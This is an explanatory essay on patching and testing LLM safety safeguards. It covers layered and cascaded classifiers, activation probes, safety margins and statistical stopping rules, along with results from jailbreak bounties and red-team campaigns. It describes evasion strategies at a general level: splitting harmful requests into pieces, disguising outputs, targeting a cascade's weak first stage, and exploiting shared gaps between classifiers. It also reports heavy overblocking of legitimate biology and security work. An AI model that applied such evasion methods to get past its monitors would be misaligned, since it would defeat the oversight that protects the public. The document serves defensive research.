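The \$14,200 is a statistical lower bound, not the measured cost of breaking the two stronger models. If a universal jailbreak exists among attacks of this kind, the researchers are 95% confident that finding it would cost at least that much. In biology, random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models, so the same bound applies to all of them and cannot be used to tell which defense is strongest.

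All these prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. They also leave out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, which may be much more effective. The comparison is better evidence that two of the models were easy to break than that the other two were secure.

Comparing Grok 4.5 with the older Grok 4.3 also shows that an improvement can be limited to one domain. The expert-designed attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more.

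### When the attacker improves

An AI attacker's success depends on the target model's capability as well as its own. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models and found that the attacker's success rate falls sharply once the target is more capable than the attacker.

A capable model may still have poor safeguards, so capability alone doesn't make it secure. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, Davies reports that general capability accounts for only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to jailbreaks, and credits improvements to engineering work.

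When a rival releases a better model, attackers can immediately use it against a deployed model that is no more capable than before. Convergence against today's attacker therefore no longer holds once attackers improve and the defense does not. If a better attacker raises the success rate per attempt from 0.1% to 1%, the chance of success within ten attempts rises from 1.0% to 9.6%. An attacker whose accounts are each banned after 20 attempts would need five or six accounts on average instead of 50. The developer's rate limits and bans would still work as designed but provide much less protection.

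The same problem arises in training. When a developer extends a run, weakens the KL penalty or samples more answers, the optimizer may find exploits that were previously too rare to matter. Weak-to-strong hardening is an attempt to find some of them in advance. A claim that patching has converged should therefore name the attacker or training process, the amount of search it was allowed and the date of the test. If any of these changes substantially, the team needs to test again.

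## Layering classifiers so that one miss is not enough

Safety classifiers can lower the chance that each attempt succeeds, while rate limits and bans only reduce the number of attempts. A developer can use several classifiers together. How much an extra one adds depends on whether it misses the same attacks as the others, and on how the developer connects them.

### Training from written rules

Anthropic's classifiers start from a *constitution*, a written list of permitted and forbidden content. In an example from Anthropic's announcement of the first version, the rules permit recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Sharma and colleagues had a language model without safety training write requests and answers for every category on the list. They then translated and paraphrased these examples and rewrote many in the style of known jailbreaks. They trained the classifiers on the results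 and on ordinary harmless requests.

When a new threat appears, the team can edit the rules and generate new training examples. This is usually closer to a class patch than an instance patch, because the classifier trains on many versions of each kind of request. The rules also cover permitted content, such as harmless chemistry, and examples of it teach the classifier what not to block.

The first design had two classifiers. The input classifier read the user's prompt. The output classifier read only the model's answer, and after each token it estimated whether the complete answer would be harmful. If the estimate crossed a threshold, the system cut the answer off.

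Sharma and colleagues measured what each part contributed by replaying a random tenth of the prompts from their red-teaming program. With only the model's own safety training, 14% of the prompts succeeded. The input classifier cut that to 2%, and adding the output classifier cut it to 0.5%. The output classifier therefore stopped about three-quarters of the attacks that would have succeeded without it.

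### What a second layer adds

Suppose two classifiers each miss 5% of attacks, and the system blocks anything that either one flags. An attack gets through only if both miss it. If their errors are independent, that happens to 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of attacks, or one in 400.

Errors are rarely independent. If both classifiers miss a share $p$ of attacks and their misses have correlation $\rho$, the share that both miss is

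$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p).$$

If the correlation $\rho$ between two classifiers' misses is 0, their misses are independent, and if it is 1, they miss exactly the same attacks. When each classifier misses 5% of attacks ($p = 0.05$) and $\rho = 0.5$, the joint miss rate is 0.0025 + 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.95, or about 2.6%, which is about ten times the 0.25% rate for independent errors.

| Correlation of misses | Attacks that both miss | Share of the first classifier's misses that the second also misses |
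|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 53% |
| 0.9 | 4.5% | 91% |
| 1 | 5% | 100% |

Two classifiers trained on the same rules tend to share any gaps in those rules. The software that connects them can also fail in a way that defeats both. During red-teaming by Sharma and colleagues, a programming error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer.

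### Attackers look for shared gaps

The correlation between two classifiers' misses is an average over some collection of attacks, but an attacker doesn't have to choose from that collection at random. Suppose there are 100 equally common types of attack, and each classifier misses every attack of just five types, with exactly one type missed by both. The correlation is only about 0.16, and someone who picks types at random succeeds 1% of the time. But an attacker who finds the shared type can succeed every time. A lower correlation makes the shared gap smaller and harder to find, but no less useful to an attacker who has found it.

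Attackers may also be able to defeat the classifiers one at a time. Suppose each of two classifiers misses one trick in 20. If their errors are independent, finding a single trick that beats both takes 400 attempts on average. If the attacker can tell which classifier blocked an attempt, and can combine tricks, finding one for each takes about 20 + 20 = 40 attempts.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a weakness in Anthropic's first design. Attackers split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces to get past the input classifier, then had the model disguise its answer to get past the output classifier. Some of the disguised answers could be understood only alongside the question, which the output classifier never saw.

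Such tricks make the model worse at the task, which limits their use to an attacker. The researchers tried two of these attacks with Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The model's accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one attack and to 49% with the other. This difference worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find other methods that reduce accuracy less.

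Anthropic responded with an *exchange classifier*, which reads the answer together with the question while the model is writing. A code word that looks innocent in an answer is easier to recognize next to the prompt that introduced it. A request split into pieces often becomes recognizable too, once the model starts combining them. The researchers ran their input classifier on the whole exchange, so they didn't need to train a new kind of classifier.

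After one classifier replaced two, red-teamers found serious weaknesses at less than half the earlier rate per query, although the safeguards cost 50% more to run. The number of layers alone is therefore a poor guide to the strength of a defense.

### Cascades

A *cascade* saves money by running a cheap classifier on everything and an expensive one only on what the cheap one finds suspicious. If the first stage costs $c_1$ per exchange, the second costs $c_2$, and the first escalates a fraction $f$ of traffic, the average cost is

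$$c_1 + f c_2.$$

In Anthropic's first cascade, the first-stage classifier used about a third as much compute as the second-stage classifier and escalated roughly 10% of exchanges to it. The cascade therefore used about 1/3 + 0.1 = 0.43 times the compute needed to run the second-stage classifier on every exchange, and the first stage accounted for 77% of that.

When both classifiers judge every exchange and either can block it, an attack has to get past both. In a simple cascade, the second classifier checks only what the first escalates, and the system blocks only what the second flags, so an attack succeeds if it gets past either one. The table compares the two arrangements for classifiers that each miss 5% of attacks and wrongly flag 1% of harmless requests, assuming their errors are independent.

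| Arrangement | Attacks missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 5% | 1% |
| Both judge everything, either can block | 0.25% | 1.99% |
| Simple cascade | 9.75% | 0.01% |

Designers compensate by setting the first stage to escalate readily, since a false alarm there leads only to a second check, not a refusal. If the first stage in the example missed 0.5% of attacks instead of 5%, the cascade would miss about 5.5%, only slightly more than the second classifier alone.

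That calculation assumes that attackers don't adapt to the first stage. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues point out in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that if an attacker can get the weak model to confidently classify a prompt as harmless, the prompt never reaches the stronger model. On their fixed test set, some cascades did slightly better than the strongest classifier alone. The researchers think the first stage cleared many harmless requests that the strong classifier would have flagged by mistake, but relatively few attacks. They warn that this advantage may not hold against attackers who target the first stage.

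### A probe on the model's activations

The final system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* uses a *linear probe* as its first stage. While a language model processes text, it computes many numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score for how harmful the exchange looks.

The probe adds little computation because it uses activations the model already computes. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, the researchers estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

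A probe that reacts to every suspicious word would interrupt many harmless answers. The researchers therefore averaged its scores over 16 tokens during training. They also gave more weight to the places where its harm scores were highest, so that it could score an answer's harmless opening as harmless even if the answer later became dangerous. Probes trained without either change let the most attacks through.

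Anthropic ran the system on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it affect the answers. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The probe uses almost no compute, so the system needs close to 5.5% of the compute required to run that classifier on all traffic, compared with 43% for the earlier cascade.

For escalated exchanges, the system combines the two scores:

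$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

Positive scores indicate that an exchange is harmful, and negative scores that it is harmless. If the probe gives 4 and the classifier gives −2, the combined score is 1.3, which still indicates harm. In a simple cascade, the classifier alone would have cleared this exchange. Here an attack that reaches the second stage has to keep the combined score low.

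The researchers had reason to expect a probe and a separate classifier to complement each other. They collected about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work wasn't used to train the classifiers, then compared how the probe and two separate classifiers ranked them. The two classifiers' rankings agreed with each other more than the probe's agreed with the Haiku classifier's. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier stopped substantially more attacks than either did alone, while combining the two classifiers helped only modestly. All three were trained on the same kind of data, so the difference probably arises because the probe uses the guarded model's activations while the classifiers process the text themselves.

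This test shares some limits with the arithmetic above. The attacks were fixed, and how closely the classifiers' rankings agree is not the same as how often they miss the same attack. The researchers also chose each combination's weights using the same exchanges they tested it on, although equal weights did nearly as well for the probe and the Haiku classifier. Better evidence comes from red-teamers who attacked the complete system and found only one serious weakness.

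The probe can still clear an exchange by itself, and it does so for about 94.5% of traffic. It is unclear whether attackers can easily exploit this. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* argues that a model's internal representations are much harder to manipulate than its output. Cunningham and colleagues cautioned that a probe might hold up less well than a separate classifier because it is part of the model under attack.

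Anthropic has since added a check that doesn't depend on the probe's decision. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes adding a short instruction after each of Claude's responses for the model to assess the conversation. On Claude Fable 5, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a 1% false-positive rate.

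The assessment comes after the answer, so it is mainly useful for finding misuse, not preventing it. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods did not identify. Its misses therefore evidently differ somewhat from theirs, even though a model that a jailbreak has just fooled might be expected to misjudge the conversation as well.

### Google's probes for Gemini

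Google has also put probes into its public Gemini models. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognize requests for help with cyberattacks. In their cascade, the probe clears prompts that score below a lower threshold and flags those above an upper one, and a language model classifies the rest. Because the probe alone decides on prompts outside the middle range, it can wrongly flag a harmless prompt or let an attack through.

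The best cascade sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash and had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone, with false alarms on ordinary requests weighted most heavily. Sending more prompts than that to Flash made the results worse. Another setting did better than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error mostly overlap, so these rankings are uncertain.

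The misses on different kinds of attack show why the two might work well together, and where they might not.

| Kind of attack | Missed by the probe | Missed by Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Short, direct requests | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Requests inside very long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Conversations that gradually turn malicious | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Published jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Requests that an AI model disguised in a story | 42.5% | 20.7% |

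An attacker would choose the kind of attack in the last row. Even if both classifiers judged every prompt and their errors were independent, about 9% of those attacks would get past both. Kramár and colleagues say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defense.

Tests on very long prompts also revealed a weakness that tests on short ones would have missed. A simple probe that averages its score over the whole prompt missed 14% of short attacks but 99% of those in very long prompts, because the harmless text diluted the signal. The researchers' better probes, which look for the highest score in any short stretch of text, handled long prompts well despite being trained only on short ones.

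### Refusals and computing costs

Sharma and colleagues' prototype, which red-teamers attacked for the $15,000 prizes, refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Some of its strength came from a setting too strict to use in practice, as with the KernelBench verifier that rejected every honest solution. The team then wrote more rules about harmless content, reset the thresholds and built the classifiers from a smaller model.

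The improved version, which covered only chemical weapons, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computing requirements by 23.7%. The sample of 5,000 conversations had about 19 extra refusals, too few to be statistically significant.

The system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* would have refused 0.05% of traffic, and Anthropic estimates its compute overhead at roughly 1%. Comparing 0.05% with the first design's 0.38% exaggerates the improvement, because the two figures come from different rules and traffic. The researchers rebuilt the first design for comparison, and it refused only 0.073%.

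| Design | Computing cost, relative to the first design | Share of traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 28% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5% | 0.050% |

By this comparison, the new design cut computation about 29-fold but refusals by only about a third. The final step saved a large amount of computation but made refusals slightly more common.

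An average over all traffic also doesn't show which users get refused. In Google's tests, the probe wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary short requests but 6.7% of legitimate cybersecurity questions. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 0.3% and 14%. A security engineer could therefore run into refusals every day while most users never see one. Text the user didn't write may also trigger a refusal. According to Anthropic's support page for its current Opus models, the classifiers also check files, search results and anything else the model reads.

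### The safety margin

A developer can also make a classifier harder to evade by having it block requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this zone of deliberate overblocking a *safety margin*. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100, and harmful ones score at least 80. With the threshold at 80, a jailbreak that lowers the score by one point may be enough to get a harmful request through. With the threshold at 50, the jailbreak has to lower the score by more than 30 points, and a weaker one unlocks only requests that were probably safe anyway. But every harmless request scoring between 50 and 80 gets blocked too.

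Anthropic gave Claude Fable 5 a much larger margin than any earlier model because of its hacking abilities. In cybersecurity, the margin mostly covers what Anthropic calls low-risk dual use, such as scanning publicly accessible systems or finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find. When a classifier blocks a request, a less capable model answers it instead, so a false alarm inconveniences the user less, and an attacker who triggers the classifier gets only the weaker model's help.

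Patches can increase overblocking. After researchers at Amazon found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the method in over 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

The margin was widest in biology, where Anthropic at first blocked almost every question. *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, from Understanding AI, reports that the system switched to the weaker model when a reporter asked "What is protein?", although the same question got a normal answer soon afterwards. Anthropic had expected fewer than 5% of sessions to trigger a switch, according to IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5*. Scientific work was affected much more than that average suggests. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's score on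 GPQA Diamond falls from 93% to 56% if refusals count as wrong answers.

In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the biology rules to describe harmless uses in detail, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that switches to the weaker model fell by about 85% in testing. Much of the original margin had therefore compensated for a classifier that couldn't yet tell harmless biology from dangerous biology. Even with better rules, some cases remain hard because the same request could come from a drug developer or from somebody making a weapon. Fable 5 still passes questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research.

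## Estimating what is left and deciding when to stop

A patching campaign usually ends with a run of attacks that all fail. Perhaps no exploit is left, but the attackers may also have been unlucky or tried the wrong things. Statistical methods can help estimate how much bad luck to allow for, but they are much less informative about attacks that nobody tried.

### Reading a run of failures

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ attempts all fail is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

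$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If the true success rate were higher than $3/n$, $n$ straight failures would happen less than 5% of the time. Statisticians therefore use $3/n$ as a 95% upper limit on the rate, a method they call the rule of three. The last column of the table shows what an attacker could do if the true rate were at that limit.

| Attempts, all failed | Upper limit on the success rate | Chance that 1,000 further attempts include a success |
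|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 26% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 3% |

Even after a thousand failed attacks in a row, the success rate per attempt could plausibly be as high as 0.3%, and a safeguard that weak would almost certainly fail against someone willing to make another thousand attempts. To be confident that an attacker with 1,000 attempts has at most a 1% chance of success, a team needs about 300,000 failed attacks in a row. A single success among 1,000 attempts raises the upper limit on the success rate from 0.3% to about 0.47%.

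These figures depend heavily on the attempts being independent. If the 1,000 attempts are really 20 ideas, each reworded 50 times, the evidence may be closer to 20 attempts than to 1,000. With 20 attempts, the upper limit is about 14%.

### The chance that the next finding is new

When some attacks do succeed, the team can ask whether it has already seen most kinds of exploit. Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good devised a simple estimate for problems of this sort. If a search has produced $N$ findings, and $f_1$ of them belong to a kind that turned up only once, then

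$$P(\text{next finding is of a new kind}) \approx \frac{f_1}{N}.$$

If red-teamers report 60 successful attacks and 12 of these are the only example of their kind, the estimated chance that the next successful attack will be of a new kind is 12/60, or 20%. We can justify this estimate by removing each attack in turn and checking whether the other 59 include one of the same kind. For 12 of the attacks they don't, so the removed attack would have been of a new kind 20% of the time.

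The estimate doesn't show how many kinds of exploit are left. The 20% might come from one common kind that the red-teamers missed or from hundreds of rare ones. The estimate is also imprecise because there are so few findings, and the true figure could easily be 10% or 30%.

Patching during the search spoils the estimate. If the team closes each kind of exploit as soon as somebody finds it, no kind can turn up twice, so every finding looks new and the formula gives 100%. The team should therefore collect findings against one frozen version and patch afterwards. It should also decide beforehand what counts as a kind. Sorting the same 60 attacks into five broad groups might leave no group with only one attack, which would reduce the estimate to zero without making the system safer.

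### When the attacker adapts

Both formulas are reliable only if future attempts resemble past ones. An adaptive attacker learns from each failure, so its chance of success can rise during the run. It might fail 1,000 times while working out what a classifier reacts to, then succeed on the next attempt. After those 1,000 failures, the rule of three would put the success rate below 0.3%.

This problem arose in KataGo's nine rounds of training. More games against the eight earlier attackers would have tightened the statistical limit on how often they win, but would not have shown how often a newly trained attacker could win.

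A team can partly solve this by counting whole campaigns instead of attempts. Each campaign starts fresh, and its attacker can adapt until the budget runs out. If 20 such campaigns all fail, the 95% upper limit on the chance that a similar campaign succeeds is about 14%. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 campaigns, all of which must fail. Few companies could hire 300 human teams, but they could run an AI attacker from scratch 300 times. Those runs may share the same blind spots, so the result applies only to attackers of that type.

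### Why rare flaws make patching slow

Software testers have long noticed that progress slows as testing goes on. Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999), in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, offer a mathematical explanation. Suppose a fraction $E_i$ of random tests triggers bug $i$, and developers fix each bug when a test triggers it. Bug $i$ then survives $t$ tests with probability of about $e^{-E_i t}$. Setting this to 5% gives $E_i \approx 3/t$, which is the rule of three again.

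A single bug's survival chance falls exponentially, but a large system has many bugs, and some are far harder to trigger than others. After $t$ tests, developers have fixed most of the bugs that tests trigger much more often than once in $t$ tries. Bugs that tests trigger much less often are still there but cause few failures. Most remaining failures come from bugs in between. Adding up all of them, Brady and colleagues find that the overall failure rate is roughly

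$$\sum_i E_i e^{-E_i t} \approx \frac{k}{t},$$

where $k$ is a constant smaller than the original number of bugs. The number of bugs left falls only with the logarithm of $t$.

Suppose $k$ is 10. One test in 100 still fails after 1,000 tests, one in 1,000 after 10,000, and one in 10,000 after 100,000. Each tenfold increase removes about 23 bugs, but the first increase takes 9,000 more tests and the second takes 90,000. After 100,000 tests, at \$2 a test, finding one more bug would cost about \$20,000.

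Brady and colleagues point out that an earlier study of IBM's mainframe operating systems measured the same $1/t$ pattern. The pattern also fits a rule of thumb among engineers, who expect to test software for at least 10,000 hours if it is to run for 10,000 hours between failures.

Small systems can do much better. If a program has only five bugs and each shows up in one test out of 100, the chance that any survive 1,000 tests is about 0.02%. A team can check which pattern it faces by multiplying the current failure rate by the total number of tests so far. If the product stays about the same as testing continues, many rare flaws probably remain. If it falls toward zero, this method of testing is running out of flaws to find.

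The model assumes that the tests don't change in character. Brady and colleagues say a test team usually makes rapid progress and then reaches diminishing returns, but a different tester who takes over often finds important bugs quickly. They recommend having testers work in parallel instead of one after another, since each would then find bugs more often.

### One attacker against a large defender

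Ross Anderson, one of the three researchers, applied this to security in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). In his example, Paddy wants to break into a British Army computer and Brian has to stop him. Paddy needs only one bug that Brian has missed. The software has a million bugs, and each takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. Paddy can test for 1,000 hours a year. Brian can test for 10 million, because he has experts, the source code and help from allied governments.

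Anderson writes that after a year Paddy has found one bug and Brian 100,000, so Brian has a 10% chance of having found Paddy's. Both of Brian's figures are ten times too high. If there are a million bugs and each takes a billion hours to find, testers find one bug per 1,000 hours. At that rate Paddy does find one in a year, but Brian finds 10,000, which is 1% of the total, so he has a 1% chance of having found Paddy's.

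The correction makes the defender's position worse than Anderson claimed. He expected Brian to find the bug within ten years, but his own assumptions give Brian less than a 10% chance by then. Brian would need about 300 years to have a 95% chance, even though he tests 10,000 times as much as Paddy.

Anderson mentions three ways Brian, the defender, might overcome Paddy's advantage. Perhaps only 1% of the bugs affect security, although Paddy could then recruit 100 helpers. One fix might remove a large share of the bugs, as when a new compiler prevents a common type of memory error. Or the designers could make the security-critical part small enough to find every bug in it. The last two help much more than extra testing because they don't require Brian to find Paddy's particular bug.

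Better search tools help the defender only if the defender gets them first, spends more on them, or fixes the flaws they find before attackers catch up. In the $1/t$ model, if a defender has run $t$ tests and an attacker then runs a much smaller number $m$ of the same kind, the attacker can expect to find about $km/t$ flaws. With $k = 10$ and a defender who has tested 1,000 times as much as the attacker, that is 0.01 flaws. If a new AI model lets both sides test 100 times as much, $m/t$ doesn't change, so the attacker can still expect to find about 0.01 flaws.

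A defender can estimate how much of Paddy's list it already has by asking a second team to search the same version without seeing the first team's results, then comparing what the two teams found. Suppose the first team finds 40 flaws, the second finds 30, and 24 of these are the same. The first team found 80% of the flaws the second team found, so if it found 80% of all flaws, there are about 50 in total. The two teams together know of 46, which leaves about four to find. The true number is probably higher, because both teams will tend to find the same easy flaws.

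### Evidence that flaws can run down

Records of real software can show whether the number of flaws left is falling. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, could not rule out that people find vulnerabilities in a given piece of software at a constant rate for years. If they do, patching would do little to reduce how many are left.

Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Milk or Wine*, looked for a decline in vulnerability reports for OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long put security first. They collected 140 vulnerabilities reported over seven and a half years and searched old versions of the code to find when each first appeared. This let them separate the original flaws from those added with later code.

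Of the 140 flaws, 87 were already present when the study began. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a statistically significant drop. The decline was slow, and finding half of the old flaws took at least 2.6 years. Of the seven statistical models the researchers tried, only a logarithmic one fitted the data acceptably, as the $1/t$ law would suggest. Under this model, an estimated 68% of the old flaws had been found. That share is rough because a logarithmic curve never levels off at a fixed total.

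The other 53 vulnerabilities came from code that developers added or changed during the study. The first new version brought 14, or 33 per million lines of new code, compared with 8.6 per million in the original version. Ozment and Schechter suggest that the new version's security features attracted extra attention from people looking for vulnerabilities. Later versions show fewer flaws, but people had also had less time to find them. At least 61% of the final version's code had not changed since the start, which probably limited how many new vulnerabilities replaced the old ones as they were fixed.

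Nobody recorded how hard people were searching, so fewer reports might mean fewer flaws, or only that people had lost interest in OpenBSD. Grouping closely related reports as one vulnerability may also have made the decline look faster than it was. A later study by Shi, Zou and colleagues, *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, covered 22 years of OpenBSD and nine years of Firefox. Both became less vulnerable with age, but newer developers did not necessarily write more secure code.

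The Firefox campaign of 2026 differs because AI models searched for bugs much more intensively. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) breaks down the 423 security bugs Mozilla fixed in April. Mozilla found 271 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it fixed in Firefox 150, and another 111 with various models and older methods. Outsiders reported the remaining 41. Of the 271, Mozilla rated 180 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low.

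These are counts of flaws, most of which are not complete exploits. Mozilla usually rates a bug by the kind of crash it causes, without building an attack. Firefox also runs web pages in isolated processes, so an attacker normally has to combine several bugs to take over the browser.

Mozilla said in May that it had not yet found all the old bugs, and later results support this. GPT-6 Cyber found 81 vulnerabilities, all high-severity, in code that Mozilla had already searched with several generations of models, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). A low yield from one model would therefore have been poor evidence of how many bugs the next would find. Because Mozilla fixes the bugs each model finds, a later model cannot find them again, so comparing the models' lists cannot show how many bugs there are in total.

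It is also hard to tell how many flaws new Firefox code is adding, because Mozilla gave no breakdown of its bugs by age. In May it planned to have models scan each change as developers add it. Counting those findings separately would show whether the number of remaining flaws is falling or new code is replacing the ones that get fixed. Published totals can't show this, and Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) warn in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that the number of official vulnerability records is not a reliable measure of security. Software companies don't have to file a record for flaws they find themselves.

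A log of serious attacks that failed is much better evidence of convergence than a lack of reports, because it shows that somebody was looking. Researchers had several times escaped Firefox's isolation by tampering with prototypes, the shared templates from which JavaScript objects inherit their behavior. Mozilla froze these prototypes by default instead of fixing the escapes one by one. When it later read the logs of its AI bug hunters, it found many attempts to escape this way, which the frozen prototypes had stopped.

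何 (2026) reports in *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* that security fixes now take 27% of the engineering effort of Mozilla's Firefox team, up from about 10% a year earlier. A team can run out of time for repairs well before it runs out of flaws to fix, so the number of known but unfixed flaws matters as much as the rate at which new ones are found.

### Writing the stopping rule in advance

A team that decides when to stop after seeing the results can easily stop because of a lucky result. Suppose attacks succeed 0.3% of the time and none of the team's patches help. Each test of 1,000 attempts still has a 5% chance of producing no successes. If the team patches and retests until it gets a clean result, it has about an even chance of getting one within 14 tests.

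Writing the rule down before the final test prevents this. The table gives an example for a chatbot with a safeguard against one type of dangerous request. Its numbers are illustrative, and a team should set its own according to how much harm a single successful attack could do.

| Part of the rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Attacker | Three outside teams and an AI attacker at least as capable as the chatbot. All know how the safeguard works and can see when it blocks them. |
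| Budget | 200 hours per outside team, 300 fresh campaigns by the AI attacker and 300,000 varied single attempts, all against one frozen version. No attack may succeed. |
| Held-out attacks | 300 attacks by people who have not seen the patches. All work on the unguarded model, and none may work on the guarded one. |
| Regression tests | Every exploit found so far, with several variants of each, rerun after every patch. The safeguard must block them all. |
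| Legitimate use | At most 4 refusals in 10,000 ordinary requests, and at most 20 in 1,000 from professionals whose work resembles the dangerous requests. |
| Reopening | Any successful attack, a change to the model or safeguard, a clearly stronger or cheaper attacker, or six months without a new test. |

The rule also has to define success, for example as an answer at least half as useful as the unguarded model's. Otherwise the team may dismiss an awkward result as only a partial success.

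If the system fails the final test, the team repairs it and tests again with new held-out attacks. Attacks that guided a repair can still serve as regression tests, but they can no longer measure how well the repair generalizes. The team should also limit the number of final tests. If it allows five, requiring 99% confidence in each keeps the overall chance of a lucky pass at or below 5%. This raises the upper limit from $3/n$ to about $4.6/n$, so the team needs about 460,000 single attempts instead of 300,000.

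Regression tests can help attackers, because they may reveal exactly how to trigger a flaw. Thomas reports in *Firefox : pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs en même temps* that Mozilla keeps some of its tests private until users have received the fix.

The same statistics apply to refusals. Four refusals in 10,000 harmless requests give a 95% upper limit of about 0.09% on the refusal rate. The team has to measure this rate on the version it attacked, with the same settings. It also needs a separate limit for professionals, because an average over all traffic can hide frequent refusals of their requests.

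For a verifier used in training, the AI attacker should search at least as hard as the training run will. The legitimate-use test in this case consists of honest solutions, including unusual ones.

The team should name someone to watch for conditions that call for reopening the campaign, and give that person the authority and budget to do it. The team can detect a stronger attacker by keeping the old, unpatched version and running each new attacking model against it. If a new model finds the known exploits much faster than the previous one did, earlier failed attacks are no longer good evidence of what attackers can do, and the team needs to rerun the final test.

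## What the jailbreak campaigns measured

Since 2025, AI companies and government testers have run several large campaigns against the safeguards on language models. Attackers generally found the later safeguards harder to beat. The difference is difficult to measure because the questions, the rewards and the definition of success often changed along with the safeguards.

### Anthropic's first bounty

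Anthropic received 800 applications for the bounty on its prototype classifiers and invited 405 people, of whom about 183 actively participated. Sharma and colleagues gave them ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and told them how the defense worked. An answer counted if it scored at least half as high as an unguarded model's answer on a rubric of facts that such answers usually contain. The reward rose with the number of questions a jailbreak got the model to answer.

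Over about two months, participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports. No report answered all ten questions, and nine reports answered more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report answered more than five, and the best participant answered six across all their reports. Anthropic paid out \$95,000.

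The result depended heavily on the choice of questions. More than 30 reports included an answer to the easiest question, but only four included an answer to the hardest. If all ten questions had been as easy as the easiest, someone might well have found a universal jailbreak for the same classifiers.

The rubric was a proxy too, and the red-teamers found exploits in it. In many of the best reports, they had reworded the questions to sound harmless or elicited very long answers that scored points because of their length. Sharma and colleagues believe that many of these answers were much less useful than their scores suggest.

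### The public demonstration

In February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet whose classifiers covered chemical weapons. Over a week, 339 people took part in more than 300,000 chats and spent roughly 3,700 hours, according to Anthropic. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of them, a two-person team, used what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. Another entry came close, but it required feeding the model parts of the final answer. Anthropic paid the four winners \$55,000.

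The conditions favored the attackers. They learned from an automatic grader whether each answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker could find out only by trying to follow the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have investigated accounts that kept triggering them and patched the weaknesses it found.

The prototype was probably harder to break than the system in the demonstration, since it refused 44% of ordinary traffic, but these two results alone don't prove it. If attackers find one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours on average, a campaign of 4,720 hours will find none about 28% of the time.

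### Synthetic attacks

Anthropic also tested its improved classifiers on 10,000 automatically generated jailbreak prompts, which Sharma and colleagues built from published methods, weaknesses their own red-teamers had found, and text transformations. Of these prompts, 86% succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet with only its own safety training, compared with 4.4% when the classifiers were added. No single transformation worked on all ten test questions.

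The starting rate of 86% is high partly because the researchers discarded any prompt that failed to get a harmful answer from an unguarded model. In the earlier replay of prompts from the bounty, the prototype classifiers cut success from 14% to 0.5%. That starting rate was probably lower because the red-teamers often reworded questions until the answers were no longer very harmful. The classifiers reduced success about 28-fold on the bounty prompts and 20-fold on the other collection, so the relative reduction varied less than the starting rate.

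Unlike the two fixed collections, people in the public demonstration could adapt to the classifiers, and they found a universal jailbreak within a week.

### Four later campaigns
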